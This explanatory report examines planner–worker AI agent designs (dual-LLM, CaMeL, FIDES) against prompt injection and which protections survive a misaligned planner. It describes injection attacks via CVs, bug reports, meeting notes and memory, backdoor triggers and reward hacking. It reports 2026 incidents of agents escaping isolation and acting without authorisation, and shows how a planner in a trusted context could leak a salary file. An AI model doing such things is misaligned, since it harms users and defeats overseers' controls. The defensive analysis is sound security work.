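# Planner–Worker Designs for AI Agents When the Planner May Be Misaligned

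## What are planner–worker designs for AI agents, and what attack do they stop?

A planner–worker design builds an AI agent out of two language models. The planner receives the user's request and decides which actions to take. The worker reads text that outsiders may have written, such as incoming email, web pages or shared files, and cannot take actions. Ordinary software, called the enforcement layer, passes data between them and carries out or refuses the planner's actions. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the split in 2023 to protect against outsiders who try to take over an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. Later systems, chiefly CaMeL from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Microsoft, added information-flow control, a much older technique that labels data by who may read it and who may have influenced it, then checks the labels before each action. All of these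 designs assume that the planner is benign.

### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

By itself, a language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, describes the simplest way to do this. The developer instructs the model to write a line in a fixed format, with the search terms in brackets, whenever it needs to search the user's email. A short program detects that line in the model's output, runs the search and pastes the results into the next prompt. A request like this is called a tool call. The model can only output the request, so the program that carries it out can also block it.

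Most agents run in a loop, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The loop keeps a history that begins with the developer's instructions and the user's task. On each pass, the model receives the whole history and either requests a tool call or gives its final answer. If it requests a call, the loop runs the tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. When a tool returns a stranger's email, the email therefore ends up in the same stream of text as the user's words.

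In prompt injection, an attacker exploits that mixture by writing text that the model treats as an instruction, although the developer meant it only as data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. Databases had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by making the database engine keep commands and data apart. David C doubts that language models will ever have the same fix, because a model predicts the next token from all the text so far and has no separate channel for commands. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, distinguish direct injection, where the user supplies the hostile instruction, from indirect injection,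 where an adversary leaves it in outside content for the agent to find. Planner–worker designs address the indirect kind. A hijacked planner is one that has been steered by such text.

The damage a prompt injection can do depends on the agent's tools. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on a public code repository. An attacker files a normal-looking report with a footer that claims the user has authorised access to the project's secrets and asks the agent to read them and post them as a comment. If the model complies, the secrets become public. Attackers already attempt prompt injection outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency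 payments. A month earlier, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a body that publishes rankings of software security risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", according to Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

Many defences try to make the model harder to fool by training it to ignore instructions inside data, marking untrusted passages, or running a second model as a filter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) classes all of these as heuristics that make attacks harder but guarantee nothing. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to each one. Asking the user to approve every action is sounder in principle, but users who see too many requests start clicking "OK" without reading.

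The alternative is to accept that a model which reads hostile text may follow any instructions in it, and to design the system so that doing so causes little harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a strict version of this principle, in which untrusted input, once an agent has read it, must be unable to trigger any action that harms the system or the world around it.

### The dual-LLM pattern

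Willison's design was an early attempt to meet that standard. He called the planner the privileged LLM (large language model) and the worker the quarantined LLM. A third component, the controller, is regular software with no model in it, and is the earliest form of the enforcement layer.

In an example from DeepMind's CaMeL paper, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An agent with a single model would read the notes and then act, so anyone able to write in the notes could try to give it orders. The steps below are this report's adaptation of Willison's dual-LLM pattern to the task; his own illustration summarises an email.

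1. The controller hands the request to the planner, which sees the request and nothing else.
2. The planner asks for the notes file and for its contents to go into a variable, `$VAR1`. The controller fetches the file, stores the text under that name, and tells the planner only that the step is done.
3. The planner asks the worker to find Bob's email address in `$VAR1`. The controller replaces the name with the real text, runs the worker on it, and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
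4. In the same way the planner has the worker extract the document's title, as `$VAR3`, and asks for the document with that title, which the controller stores as `$VAR4`.
5. The planner asks for an email to `$VAR2` with `$VAR4` attached. The controller fills in both values and sends it.

The planner never sees an address, a title or any of the notes, and refers to them only by label. The notes may contain an order to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, and the worker may be fooled by it. But the worker has no tools, so it can't forward anything, and the planner never reads the order.

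The protection depends on keeping the worker's free text away from the planner. Willison allows one exception, for workers that sort a text into one of a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the answer is exactly one of those categories and pass it to the planner, since a category name leaves no room for a further instruction. The planner sees only a variable name in place of anything longer. Willison acknowledges that such assistants are harder to build and less pleasant to use, and that a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection.

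In Dongol's formal model of agents, an injection against a dual-LLM agent can only corrupt an answer, not add a tool call.

That still leaves the design open to attack, because the worker's answer can be an email address. Suppose someone has added a line to the meeting notes that gives the address of Mallory, an attacker, as Bob's new one. The worker returns Mallory's address, and the controller stores it as `$VAR2`. The planner then makes the calls the user wanted, in the right order, but the document goes to Mallory. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits the DeepMind team with finding this flaw and says it was new to him.

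Security engineers distinguish control flow, which is the choice and order of actions, from data flow, which is the passage of values from one action to the next. The dual-LLM pattern protects control flow but not data flow. Girrens and Wang (2026) add in *SPA* that an attack on data flow need not contain an instruction. A false address in the notes, written as a statement of fact, works as well as a command to the worker, and a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would miss it.

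### CaMeL: a plan in code and a tag on every value

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") keeps the two models and changes what the planner produces. The planner no longer issues one request at a time. It writes a complete program, in a restricted form of Python, before anyone has opened the notes. A program for the Bob task might look like this (the code is this text's own, modelled on Willison's sample):

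```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_worker("Find Bob's email address", notes, type=Email)
title   = ask_worker("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes, type=Text)
doc     = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=doc)
```

An interpreter, also ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls itself. In the program, the worker is only a function that takes text and returns a value of a stated type. Because the program is written before the untrusted text arrives, the text cannot rewrite it. The text can still affect which branch of the program runs. If the planner had written "if the notes mention a deadline, mark the email urgent", the notes would determine whether the email is marked urgent. The guarantee, as Peters-Gill and colleagues put it, is that untrusted data may select among the paths already in the plan but cannot create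 new ones.

So far this is a tidier form of the dual-LLM pattern, and Bob's address is as vulnerable as before. CaMeL fixes this with its tags, called capabilities. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), these record the sources a value came from and who may read it. The interpreter attaches a tag to every value and tracks which values it computed from which others. In the program above, `address` comes from `notes`, so it is tagged as coming from an untrusted source even if it looks harmless. A corrupted worker can put a false value into `address`, but it cannot relabel the value as trustworthy.

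Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, a small Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Willison's sketch of a policy for `send_email` allows the message if the recipient is a known, trusted address and otherwise asks the user. A policy can also compare the recipient with the list of people allowed to read the attachment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives the example that CaMeL's policies can stop a confidential document from going to an unauthorised recipient even when the worker took the address from injected text. In Bob's case, the worker still takes Mallory's address from the planted line and the program still reaches its last step, but the interpreter refuses to send the document because Mallory is not among its permitted readers.

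The document's title is still vulnerable. An attacker who tampers with the notes could change the title instead of the address, and Bob would then receive a different file. If Bob also has permission to read that file, a policy that only checks who may read it would allow the transfer. A stricter policy could require the title to come from a trusted source, but the user said the title is in the notes, so that policy would block the user's task as well as the attack.

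Much therefore depends on the policies, which someone has to write for each tool. Girrens and Wang's main reservation about CaMeL is that its guarantee is only as good as each policy, although the policies can express more than a uniform rule about labels could. The tags must also stay attached to the data wherever it goes. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each running CaMeL with its policies switched off to test control flow alone. One agent read a database of job applicants, one coordinated, and one sent messages. The coordinator's request to the messaging agent included a summary of the database, which contained a line planted there by an attacker. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as a trusted user's instruction and added an email to an outside address, although each agent, taken alone, had kept its control flow intact. Their remedy was a separate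 channel between agents for untrusted values, so that a value hidden from one planner stays hidden from the next.

The worker can be a smaller, cheaper model than the planner, because pulling an address out of a page is easier than writing a correct program. Willison points out that the worker could run on the user's own machine. The company hosting the planner would then never see the user's files.

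### Labels and joins in FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses simpler, more uniform tags. It also keeps the agent loop. Its planner chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, whereas CaMeL's planner commits to a program at the start. The FIDES approach is more flexible, but it requires the system to track what the planner has read.

Every piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label records whether an untrusted source may have influenced the data, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. In the basic form, integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and confidentiality is either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). The symbol ⊑, read as "may flow to", orders each pair of levels: T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H. Trusted data may go where untrusted data is acceptable, and public data may go where secret data is acceptable,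 but not the other way round.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the lowest label at or above both. With two-level labels, the join is the more restrictive label, so T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H. For example, a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. An ordered set in which any two elements have a join is a join-semilattice, though papers on information flow mostly use the term "lattice".

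Two levels of secrecy are too coarse for an office, where most documents are open to some colleagues and closed to others. FIDES can therefore use the set of permitted readers itself as the confidentiality label. The join is then the intersection of the sets, since only a person entitled to read both sources should read what the agent makes of them. Costa and colleagues give this calculation:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

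A could read the first document but not the second, and D the second but not the first, so neither may see a text drawn from both. A smaller set of readers is a more restrictive label and so ranks higher in the order, with S ⊑ R when every member of R also belongs to S. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an everyday example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya's email contains early sales figures, and Marco's asks about them, but Marco is not yet allowed to see them. After reading both, the agent writes a reply whose permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The system will not send that reply to Marco on its own authority.

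Labels are harder to track through a language model than through an ordinary program, because nobody can say with certainty which of the messages a model has read influenced its output. FIDES cautiously gives the output the join of the labels of everything in the model's context. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary on the paper of the same name, likewise reasons that any contact with possibly malicious text taints the whole output. Under this rule, once a planner reads one untrusted email, its context stays untrusted and every later decision inherits that label.

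Hidden variables keep this from happening immediately. When a tool returns a result, the enforcement layer compares the result's label with the label of the planner's current context. If the result would raise the context's label, the layer stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Otherwise the planner sees the full result. The layer can do this field by field. In a list of emails, for example, the planner can still see the dates if they are labelled trusted, while variable names such as `#read_emails_0.subject` replace the subject lines.

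The planner can pass a variable straight to another tool, as in Willison's pattern, or have the worker extract something from it into a new variable. It can also read the variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label and any restrictions that follow. Costa and colleagues add another option for tasks where the planner must learn something in order to continue. The worker answers a yes-or-no question about the hidden text, software restricts the answer to yes or no, and the planner reads only that answer. An injected instruction is hard to fit in one bit, so a policy may accept the answer in a decision that otherwise requires trusted data. This kind of authorised change from untrusted to trusted, whether of data or of a decision, is called endorsement.

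### The check before a tool call, and the two rules

Each tool call the planner requests carries the label of the context in which the planner decided to make it. Each argument also has its own label, which may be more restrictive, because the enforcement layer replaces variable names with stored values that keep their original labels. The layer compares all these labels with the tool's policy, without using a model, and then runs the call, blocks it, or asks the user to decide. Microsoft has built this mechanism into its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, where it was experimental as of May 2026.

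Two rules provide most of the protection. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to FIDES from largely the same group, states them most clearly.

- The trusted-action rule: the enforcement layer allows a tool call if the planner decided to make it in a context labelled trusted. The rule can also require particular arguments to be trusted.
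- The permitted-flow rule: the enforcement layer lets data go only to recipients who are allowed to read it. In symbols, data with reader set S may go to recipients R only if S ⊑ R, so that every recipient is among the permitted readers.

Kolluri and colleagues apply the trusted-action rule to consequential tools in general. For tools that send data out, they allow a call if it satisfies either rule. Harmless calls, such as reading a file, don't have to satisfy either one.

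The request about Bob shows how the rules divide the work. The labels below are this report's own illustration and are based on three assumptions: the user, Bob and a colleague named Carol can all open the notes; only the user and Bob can open the document; and the notes are untrusted because others can write in them.

| Value | Integrity label | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | trusted | anyone |
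| Meeting notes | untrusted | user, Bob, Carol |
| Address and title, extracted by the worker | untrusted | user, Bob, Carol |
| Document in storage | trusted | user, Bob |
| Document as fetched | untrusted | user, Bob |

The last row joins the labels of the title and the stored file. The result is untrusted because the fetch used an untrusted title, even though the stored file was trusted. The result's readers are {user, Bob, Carol} ∩ {user, Bob} = {user, Bob}.

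The planner's context contains the request and some variable names, so it is still trusted when the planner calls the email tool. Costa and colleagues suggest that, for messages, the trusted-action rule should cover the decision to send and the recipient, but not the content. The recipient here came from the notes, so the call fails that rule. It can still pass the permitted-flow rule. If the worker returned Bob's real address, the only recipient is a permitted reader and the email goes out. If it returned Mallory's, the call fails both rules and the layer blocks it. If the policy had not listed the recipient among the arguments that must be trusted, the trusted-action rule alone would have let Mallory's address through, because the planner's context was trusted when it decided to send the email.

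Suppose that Bob does not yet have permission to read the document, which is often why people ask to be sent one, and that the user types Bob's address into the request. The permitted-flow rule now forbids the email, but the trusted-action rule allows it because both the decision and the recipient come from trusted text. Because the document's label excludes Bob, the email is a declassification, meaning an authorised release of confidential data. Costa and colleagues assume that such a release is intentional because the planner made the decision in a trusted context.

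## Why do these designs trust the planner, and how could that trust be misplaced?

When FIDES lets the planner send Bob a document that his permissions would otherwise keep from him, it relies on the planner being trustworthy, which no label records. The label on the planner's context describes the text the planner has read, not the model reading it, so the decisions of a planner with aims of its own would carry the same "trusted" label as any other planner's.

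### What the threat models assume

A security paper's threat model states what the attacker can do and which components the defender trusts. Costa and colleagues trust the user's messages and the agent's whole configuration, including the language models, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions. Their adversary can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls. Kolluri and colleagues keep this threat model in their follow-up and list the user, the planner's model and the tool implementations as trusted.

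Related work makes the same assumption. *AgentArmor* (2025), a defence that analyses the trace of an agent's run, assumes a model that is "pre-trained and trusted". In Dongol's formal treatment, the attacker writes the untrusted documents but cannot control the plan. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) limits its proposals to indirect injection, and assumes that the prompts are trustworthy and the environment is partly compromised. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out the threat model "now standard in this literature", in which the attacker knows the whole design and adapts to it, but controls neither the enforcement layer nor the model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it behaves). This rules out an attacker tampering with the weights, but the weights may still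 encode aims that nobody intended.

Trusting the planner makes sense when the threat is prompt injection. Willison explained that threat with an older security term, the confused deputy, meaning a program that another party tricks into misusing its authority. Such a program has no harmful aims of its own, so it is enough to keep the other party from influencing it. In Costa and colleagues' motivating example, a user asks the agent to summarise some project emails for a manager, and one of the emails contains an instruction to send a message from the mailbox to an outside address. Without that email the agent would presumably have done as asked, so a defence that stops the email from influencing the choice of action solves the problem. Labels can guarantee that the email has no such influence, but engineers have no comparable guarantee about the aims a model picked up in training.

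The trusted-action rule also depends on the assumption that the model is trusted (this is the report's own inference). If the enforcement layer counted the model as an untrusted influence, every decision would be untrusted, because T ⊔ U = U, and the rule would never allow a call.

Trust in the planner can be misplaced even when the only threat comes from outsiders. Tool names and descriptions go into the planner's context so that it can choose among the tools, and Girrens and Wang point out that a malicious description can push the planner towards a compromised tool before any tool has returned a result. Willison's pattern treats everything the user types as trustworthy, which fails if someone persuades the user to paste in hostile text. In both cases, an outsider can hijack the planner through a channel that the design treats as trusted.

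### Four kinds of planner failure

The US standards agency NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026) sorts the risks of agents into three groups by source: adversarial data, which covers both prompt injection and the poisoning of training data; models with deliberately planted backdoors; and uncompromised models that threaten security anyway, for instance by pursuing misaligned objectives. Uncompromised models can also do harm by making mistakes, so this section separates mistakes from misaligned aims, which gives four kinds of failure.

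The most ordinary way for this trust to be misplaced is honest error. In the same paragraph that declares the models trusted, Costa and colleagues note that even without hostile data, a model may misread the user's intentions or make an unnecessary call, and the consequences can resemble an attack. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) addresses one version of this error, in which the planner takes a value from trusted material and puts it in the wrong place. For example, if the user's own address book lists two people called Bob, the planner may pick the wrong one even though every label involved is "trusted".

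In a hijacking, an outsider supplies the aim while the agent is running. With a backdoor, someone supplied it earlier and hid it. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a backdoor as a conditional rule for choosing actions. In slightly simplified notation, with *s* standing for everything the agent has in front of it (the conversation, its surroundings, its memory and the software around it), the probability of action *a* is

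p(a | s) = p_mal(a | s) if T(s) = 1, and p_benign(a | s) if T(s) = 0,

where T is the trigger. Whoever plants the backdoor wants the malicious behaviour to succeed when T = 1, the agent to stay useful when T = 0, and few accidental activations. The original developer could plant one, but so could someone who fine-tunes the model later or contaminates its training data. Triggers can be rare phrases, but also dates, combinations of ordinary terms, or the presence of a particular tool. A planner would encounter several of these in its trusted context, so hiding outside text from it would not reliably hide the trigger.

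A misaligned planner can cause harm without an outsider's involvement at any stage. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, explains how training can produce misaligned goals. One way is reward hacking, where a model learns to score well by means its trainers did not want. Misalignment does not require ambitious aims. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that has a legitimate goal but tries to delete a protected file, escape its sandbox or reuse an approval it obtained for something else. Such behaviour resembles honest error. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the agent would stop if it had the facts right, including that its user objects.

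The comparison below is this report's own. Saying that a model "knows" something means only that it has information that affects what it does, not that it is conscious.

| Failure | What the planner knows | Does it persist across sessions? | Do many copies fail alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | It lacks or misreads a relevant fact | The tendency does; a particular mistake may not recur | Often, on similar tasks |
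| Hijacking | It takes the outsider's instruction for part of its task | Not unless the text enters memory or files that it reads again | Only those that read the text |
| Planted backdoor | Possibly nothing unusual until the trigger appears | Yes, if it is in the weights | Yes, where the trigger appears |
| Misaligned aims | Possibly that its user would object, and what the checks allow | Yes, if training produced the aims | Probably, in similar circumstances, but not on every run |

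Hijacking can outlast a session when the agent has a memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a flaw in the ChatGPT app for macOS that let a prompt injection in a document or website write instructions into the app's "Memories" feature. The app then sent all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. The attack did not change the model's weights, and deleting the original document would not have helped. Matsuoka distinguishes such cases from both transient hijacking and backdoors in the weights, because cleaning up each one requires replacing something different.

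Shared weights make the other two failures harder to contain. Matsuoka imagines an organisation that runs the same agent on developers' laptops, on build servers and in its cloud administration. A hidden condition in a component that all the copies use could set off many of them at once, so the usual assumption that failures are independent would not hold. For the same reason, a second copy of a misaligned planner may not be a reliable check on the first. As of 5 August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public record of a complete attack, from dormant implant to coordinated destruction, although researchers had demonstrated the parts separately.

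Of the three comparisons, the one about what the planner knows is most directly relevant to information-flow control. Kolluri and colleagues tell their planner the policy on each tool and the current label of its own context, so that it can avoid actions the enforcement layer would refuse. This spares a benign planner and its user needless interruptions. A misaligned planner could use the same information to work out which harmful actions the enforcement layer would allow.

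### Agents that acted against their operators' intentions

In several incidents in 2026, agents overstepped with no outsider directing them. In July, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models broke out of their isolation and into systems belonging to OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls these actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

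The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models for the government, found a similar problem in its own laboratory that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems on 28 July, during a routine evaluation of hacking ability. Agents under test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the technical report's count of 19 instances across 122 attempts at two challenges. None of the instances succeeded, and none is known to have caused harm. AISI therefore found no such action in at least 103 of the 122 attempts, so if the cause lay in the weights, its effects did not appear on every run.

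Whether this was misalignment depends on what the agents knew. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported signs of deception, but AISI could not determine whether the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world or thought it was part of a fictional exercise (eSecurity Planet, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*). An agent that mistook a real company for part of the exercise would have made an honest error, at least about its target. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, and OpenAI said that the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". These cases therefore give little idea of how often an office assistant would misbehave.

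OpenAI has since started publishing incident reports under a new disclosure framework. The first six appeared in September, including one that involved removing the "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Because incidents can go undiscovered or undisclosed for months, any count of known incidents is probably too low. The UN panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might occur.

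### Two meanings of "trusted"

People who build isolation designs and people who study misaligned models both classify models as trusted or untrusted, but they often classify the same two models in opposite ways.

In an isolation design, trust depends on what a model has read. Kolluri and colleagues use "trusted" to refer to the integrity label, and Willison's privileged model is trusted because it takes input only from trusted sources, chiefly the user. The quarantined model could have the same weights, but Willison expects it to "go rogue at any moment" because of the text it handles. The planner is also usually the stronger model.

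Safety researchers call a model "trusted" when they think it is unlikely to be scheming, which means hiding its real aims while appearing to cooperate. They often think this because the model is too weak to plan and carry out a deception, so the strongest model available is usually the one they doubt. "Trusted monitor" uses the word in this sense.

Suppose the newest and most capable model plans the task of sending Bob a document, while a small, older model reads the meeting notes. A specialist in prompt injection would call the planner trusted and the worker untrusted, because they are asking who could have influenced each model's input. Someone worried about scheming would reverse the labels, even if they agreed on the facts, because they are asking what each model would do with clean input.

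*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides trusted from untrusted components differently. In its system, the agent submits programs, and a compiler rejects any that could leak classified data. The paper treats the cloud-hosted model behind the agent as "potentially byzantine", an engineering term for a component that may behave in any way, and explicitly includes misaligned and actively malicious models. The trusted components include an optional local model for processing classified documents. That model does roughly the worker's job, but it is trusted here because the main concern is where secrets can go.

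### Treating the model as an untrusted component

Unlike FIDES, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, makes no assumption about how the model behaves. It "neither assumes nor excludes" misalignment, reward hacking or backdoors. The paper compares the software that confines an agent's model to the core of an operating system, which must safely handle any request from a hostile program. It likewise treats the model as a possible attacker of that software. Security then depends on a trusted computing base, the set of components that have to work correctly. This contains the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy, the software that applies the policy, and any machinery for tracking labels, but not the model.

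The stated objective is to stop prohibited actions and data flows "regardless of their cause". This is useful in practice because all four kinds of failure can end in the same tool call. Software can block a file from being sent to Mallory without identifying which kind of failure led to the call.

The paper analyses eleven real attacks, all from external adversaries. It does not try to remove hallucination, sycophancy or deception from models, and it leaves aside broader questions of existential risk. It treats matching a policy to what users actually want as an open research problem, so a planner could do harm through permitted actions without violating the policy.

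One attacker in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026), a small simulation study, was a fully compromised model that always obeys the attacker and tries every variant in a library of attacks. It defeated every defence that relied on prompts or detectors. A monitor that tied permissions to the task and checked data flows blocked all the severe actions, but 23.1% of episodes still had some unauthorised effect, such as a false statement in a report that the agent was allowed to write. Checking the arguments of tool calls more closely could not prevent these effects. This attacker is closer to a perfectly obedient hijacked planner than to a misaligned one, because its attacks come from a fixed list and it has no aims of its own.

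Removing the planner from the trusted base means adding another component to it. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* treats the planner and every argument it proposes as untrusted, and allows a sensitive argument only if the user's intent authorises it. A trusted component called the intent extractor works out that intent. The threat model excludes the extractor's errors and attacks on the choice of tool.

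Security engineers and safety researchers also have reason to interpret a blocked action differently. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not count a prohibited action as a security violation if the software blocks it in time. That standard is sensible when the attack comes from an outsider. If the planner itself was the source of the attempt, blocking it prevents one action, but the model that chose the action remains in place, as does every other copy in use.

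## Which guarantees survive if the planner is misaligned?

If the planner is misaligned, outsiders still cannot rewrite its plan, and the enforcement layer can still keep a confidential file from people who have no right to read it. The trusted-action rule fails because it allows any decision the planner makes in a trusted context, including harmful ones. If developers let data out whenever either the recipient has the right to read it or the trusted-action rule is satisfied, as Kolluri and colleagues do, a misaligned planner can release confidential files. A change to the integrity labels closes that gap, but someone must then approve every consequential action.

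### Protecting the plan from outsiders

Untrusted text cannot add a step to the program that CaMeL's planner wrote in advance. This guarantee holds even if the planner is misaligned, but it does not protect against a program that was harmful from the start. If one line of the program emails a salary file to a stranger, the interpreter will run that line unless a policy blocks it.

Some of the protection is still useful if the planner is misaligned. A cue in an incoming email cannot trigger a backdoor planted in the planner if the planner never sees the email, and an accomplice outside the organisation cannot send the planner new instructions through documents that it refers to by name but never reads.

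The designs do well in tests against outside attackers. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES and simpler planners on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions. They report that 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner without policy checks, and none succeeded against any planner with the checks. The planner in those runs was GPT-4o, an ordinary commercial model, so the results measure only resistance to hijacking.

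### The trusted-action rule

In FIDES, a call's label is the join of the labels on the planner's inputs. By default, the developer's instructions and the user's request carry the lowest label in the order, trusted and public, written ⊥ ("bottom"). The list of tools has the same label. For the first decision in a session, the calculation is therefore

label(call) = label(instructions) ⊔ label(request) ⊔ label(tools) = ⊥ ⊔ ⊥ ⊔ ⊥ = ⊥

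The formula has no term for the model. Suppose the user asks for a list of next week's appointments and the planner responds with a call to delete the calendar. The call's label is still ⊥, so the trusted-action rule allows it.

The planner keeps this freedom after its first step, because hidden variables keep its context trusted whether or not it is misaligned. It can fetch, store and forward outside material by name. Its decisions stay trusted, and the rule does not restrict it, until it chooses to open a variable.

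One AgentDojo task shows how little the rule tests. It tells the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' subject lines, because outsiders can write them, and left the amounts and dates visible. The planner judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without opening any of the subject lines. Because it hadn't read them, its context was still trusted, and the enforcement layer allowed the change. The benchmark counted the task as a success, and nobody suspects GPT-4o, the planner here, of bad aims, but it took a consequential action on weak evidence.

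### The permitted-flow rule

The permitted-flow rule does not depend on what the planner has read or why it made the call, so it gives the same verdict on a given transfer whether the planner is benign, hijacked or misaligned. Costa and colleagues note that the rule does not prevent prompt injection by itself, but limits what an attack can achieve. It limits a planner with harmful aims of its own in the same way.

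Their formal analysis supports this, although they wrote it with outsiders in mind. They show that FIDES's label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. It requires that if the same sequence of tool calls runs on two data stores with the same public data but different secrets, their public data still matches afterwards. This means that no call copied a secret into a public place. The definition allows the language model to be any deterministic function from message histories to outputs. That includes a function whose every output is an attempt to leak salaries, so the property should also hold for a misaligned planner (this is the report's own inference). Explicit secrecy covers direct copying, but not what an observer could infer from the planner's choice of actions.

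The permitted-flow rule applies only to actions that send data, so it would not stop a planner from deleting the payroll folder. It also lets data move freely among permitted readers, so a planner could send HR a copy of the salary file with altered figures.

The permitted-flow rule also protects data only if the planner can't change who is permitted to read it. Suppose the agent has a tool for sharing files, and its developer has classed sharing as an ordinary consequential action, subject only to the trusted-action rule. A misaligned planner could then add a stranger to the salary file's permitted readers and send them the file in the next step, and the permitted-flow rule would allow it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* requires an authorised user, administrator or developer to establish the policy, and does not let external content expand anyone's permissions. If the planner may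 be misaligned, it must not be able to expand them either. The simplest way to prevent this is to treat sharing a file as sending it, so that the permitted-flow rule applies to both.

### One salary file under four policies

The following case is this report's own. A company keeps a salary file that only the user and HR may read. The agent can fetch it, and the enforcement layer stores it in a variable with the permitted readers {user, HR}. The planner then calls the email tool in one of three situations:

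- A hijacked planner has opened an email in which Mallory, an outsider, planted an order to send her the file. Its context is now untrusted, and so is the address it copied from the email.
- A misaligned planner has opened nothing. The user asked only for an agenda for Monday's budget meeting, but the planner calls the email tool with the salary file attached and writes in Mallory's address itself. Its context is trusted, so the address is too.
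- A benign planner has a request from the user to send the file to Dana, an outside accountant, and the user typed Dana's address. The context and the address are both trusted.

Neither Mallory nor Dana is a permitted reader, so the permitted-flow rule blocks all three calls. The trusted-action rule blocks only the first. The table shows the enforcement layer's decision on each call under each rule alone and under the two ways of combining them.

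| Policy on the email tool | Hijacked planner, to Mallory | Misaligned planner, to Mallory | Benign planner, to Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted-action rule alone | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Permitted-flow rule alone | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Either rule is enough | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Both rules must pass | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

All four policies stop the hijacked planner, the case their designers had in mind. The third policy, which Kolluri and colleagues use, usefully lets the accountant get the file the user wanted sent, as the last column shows. But it also lets the misaligned planner send the file to Mallory.

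The last two columns are the same in every row because the two calls have identical labels: a trusted decision, a trusted address, a file whose allowed readers are {user, HR}, and a recipient outside that set. Any policy that depends only on labels and reader sets must give both calls the same verdict, however it combines the rules. The labels don't record whether the user asked for the release, which is where the two calls differ.

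Requiring both the trusted-action rule and the permitted-flow rule is no stricter on a misaligned planner in a trusted context than the permitted-flow rule alone, because the trusted context already satisfies the trusted-action rule. Requiring both is stricter on a hijacked planner. If a hijacked planner sends the file to HR, a permitted reader, the permitted-flow rule allows the message but the trusted-action rule blocks it. The same message from a misaligned planner in a trusted context would satisfy both rules.

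### Robust declassification

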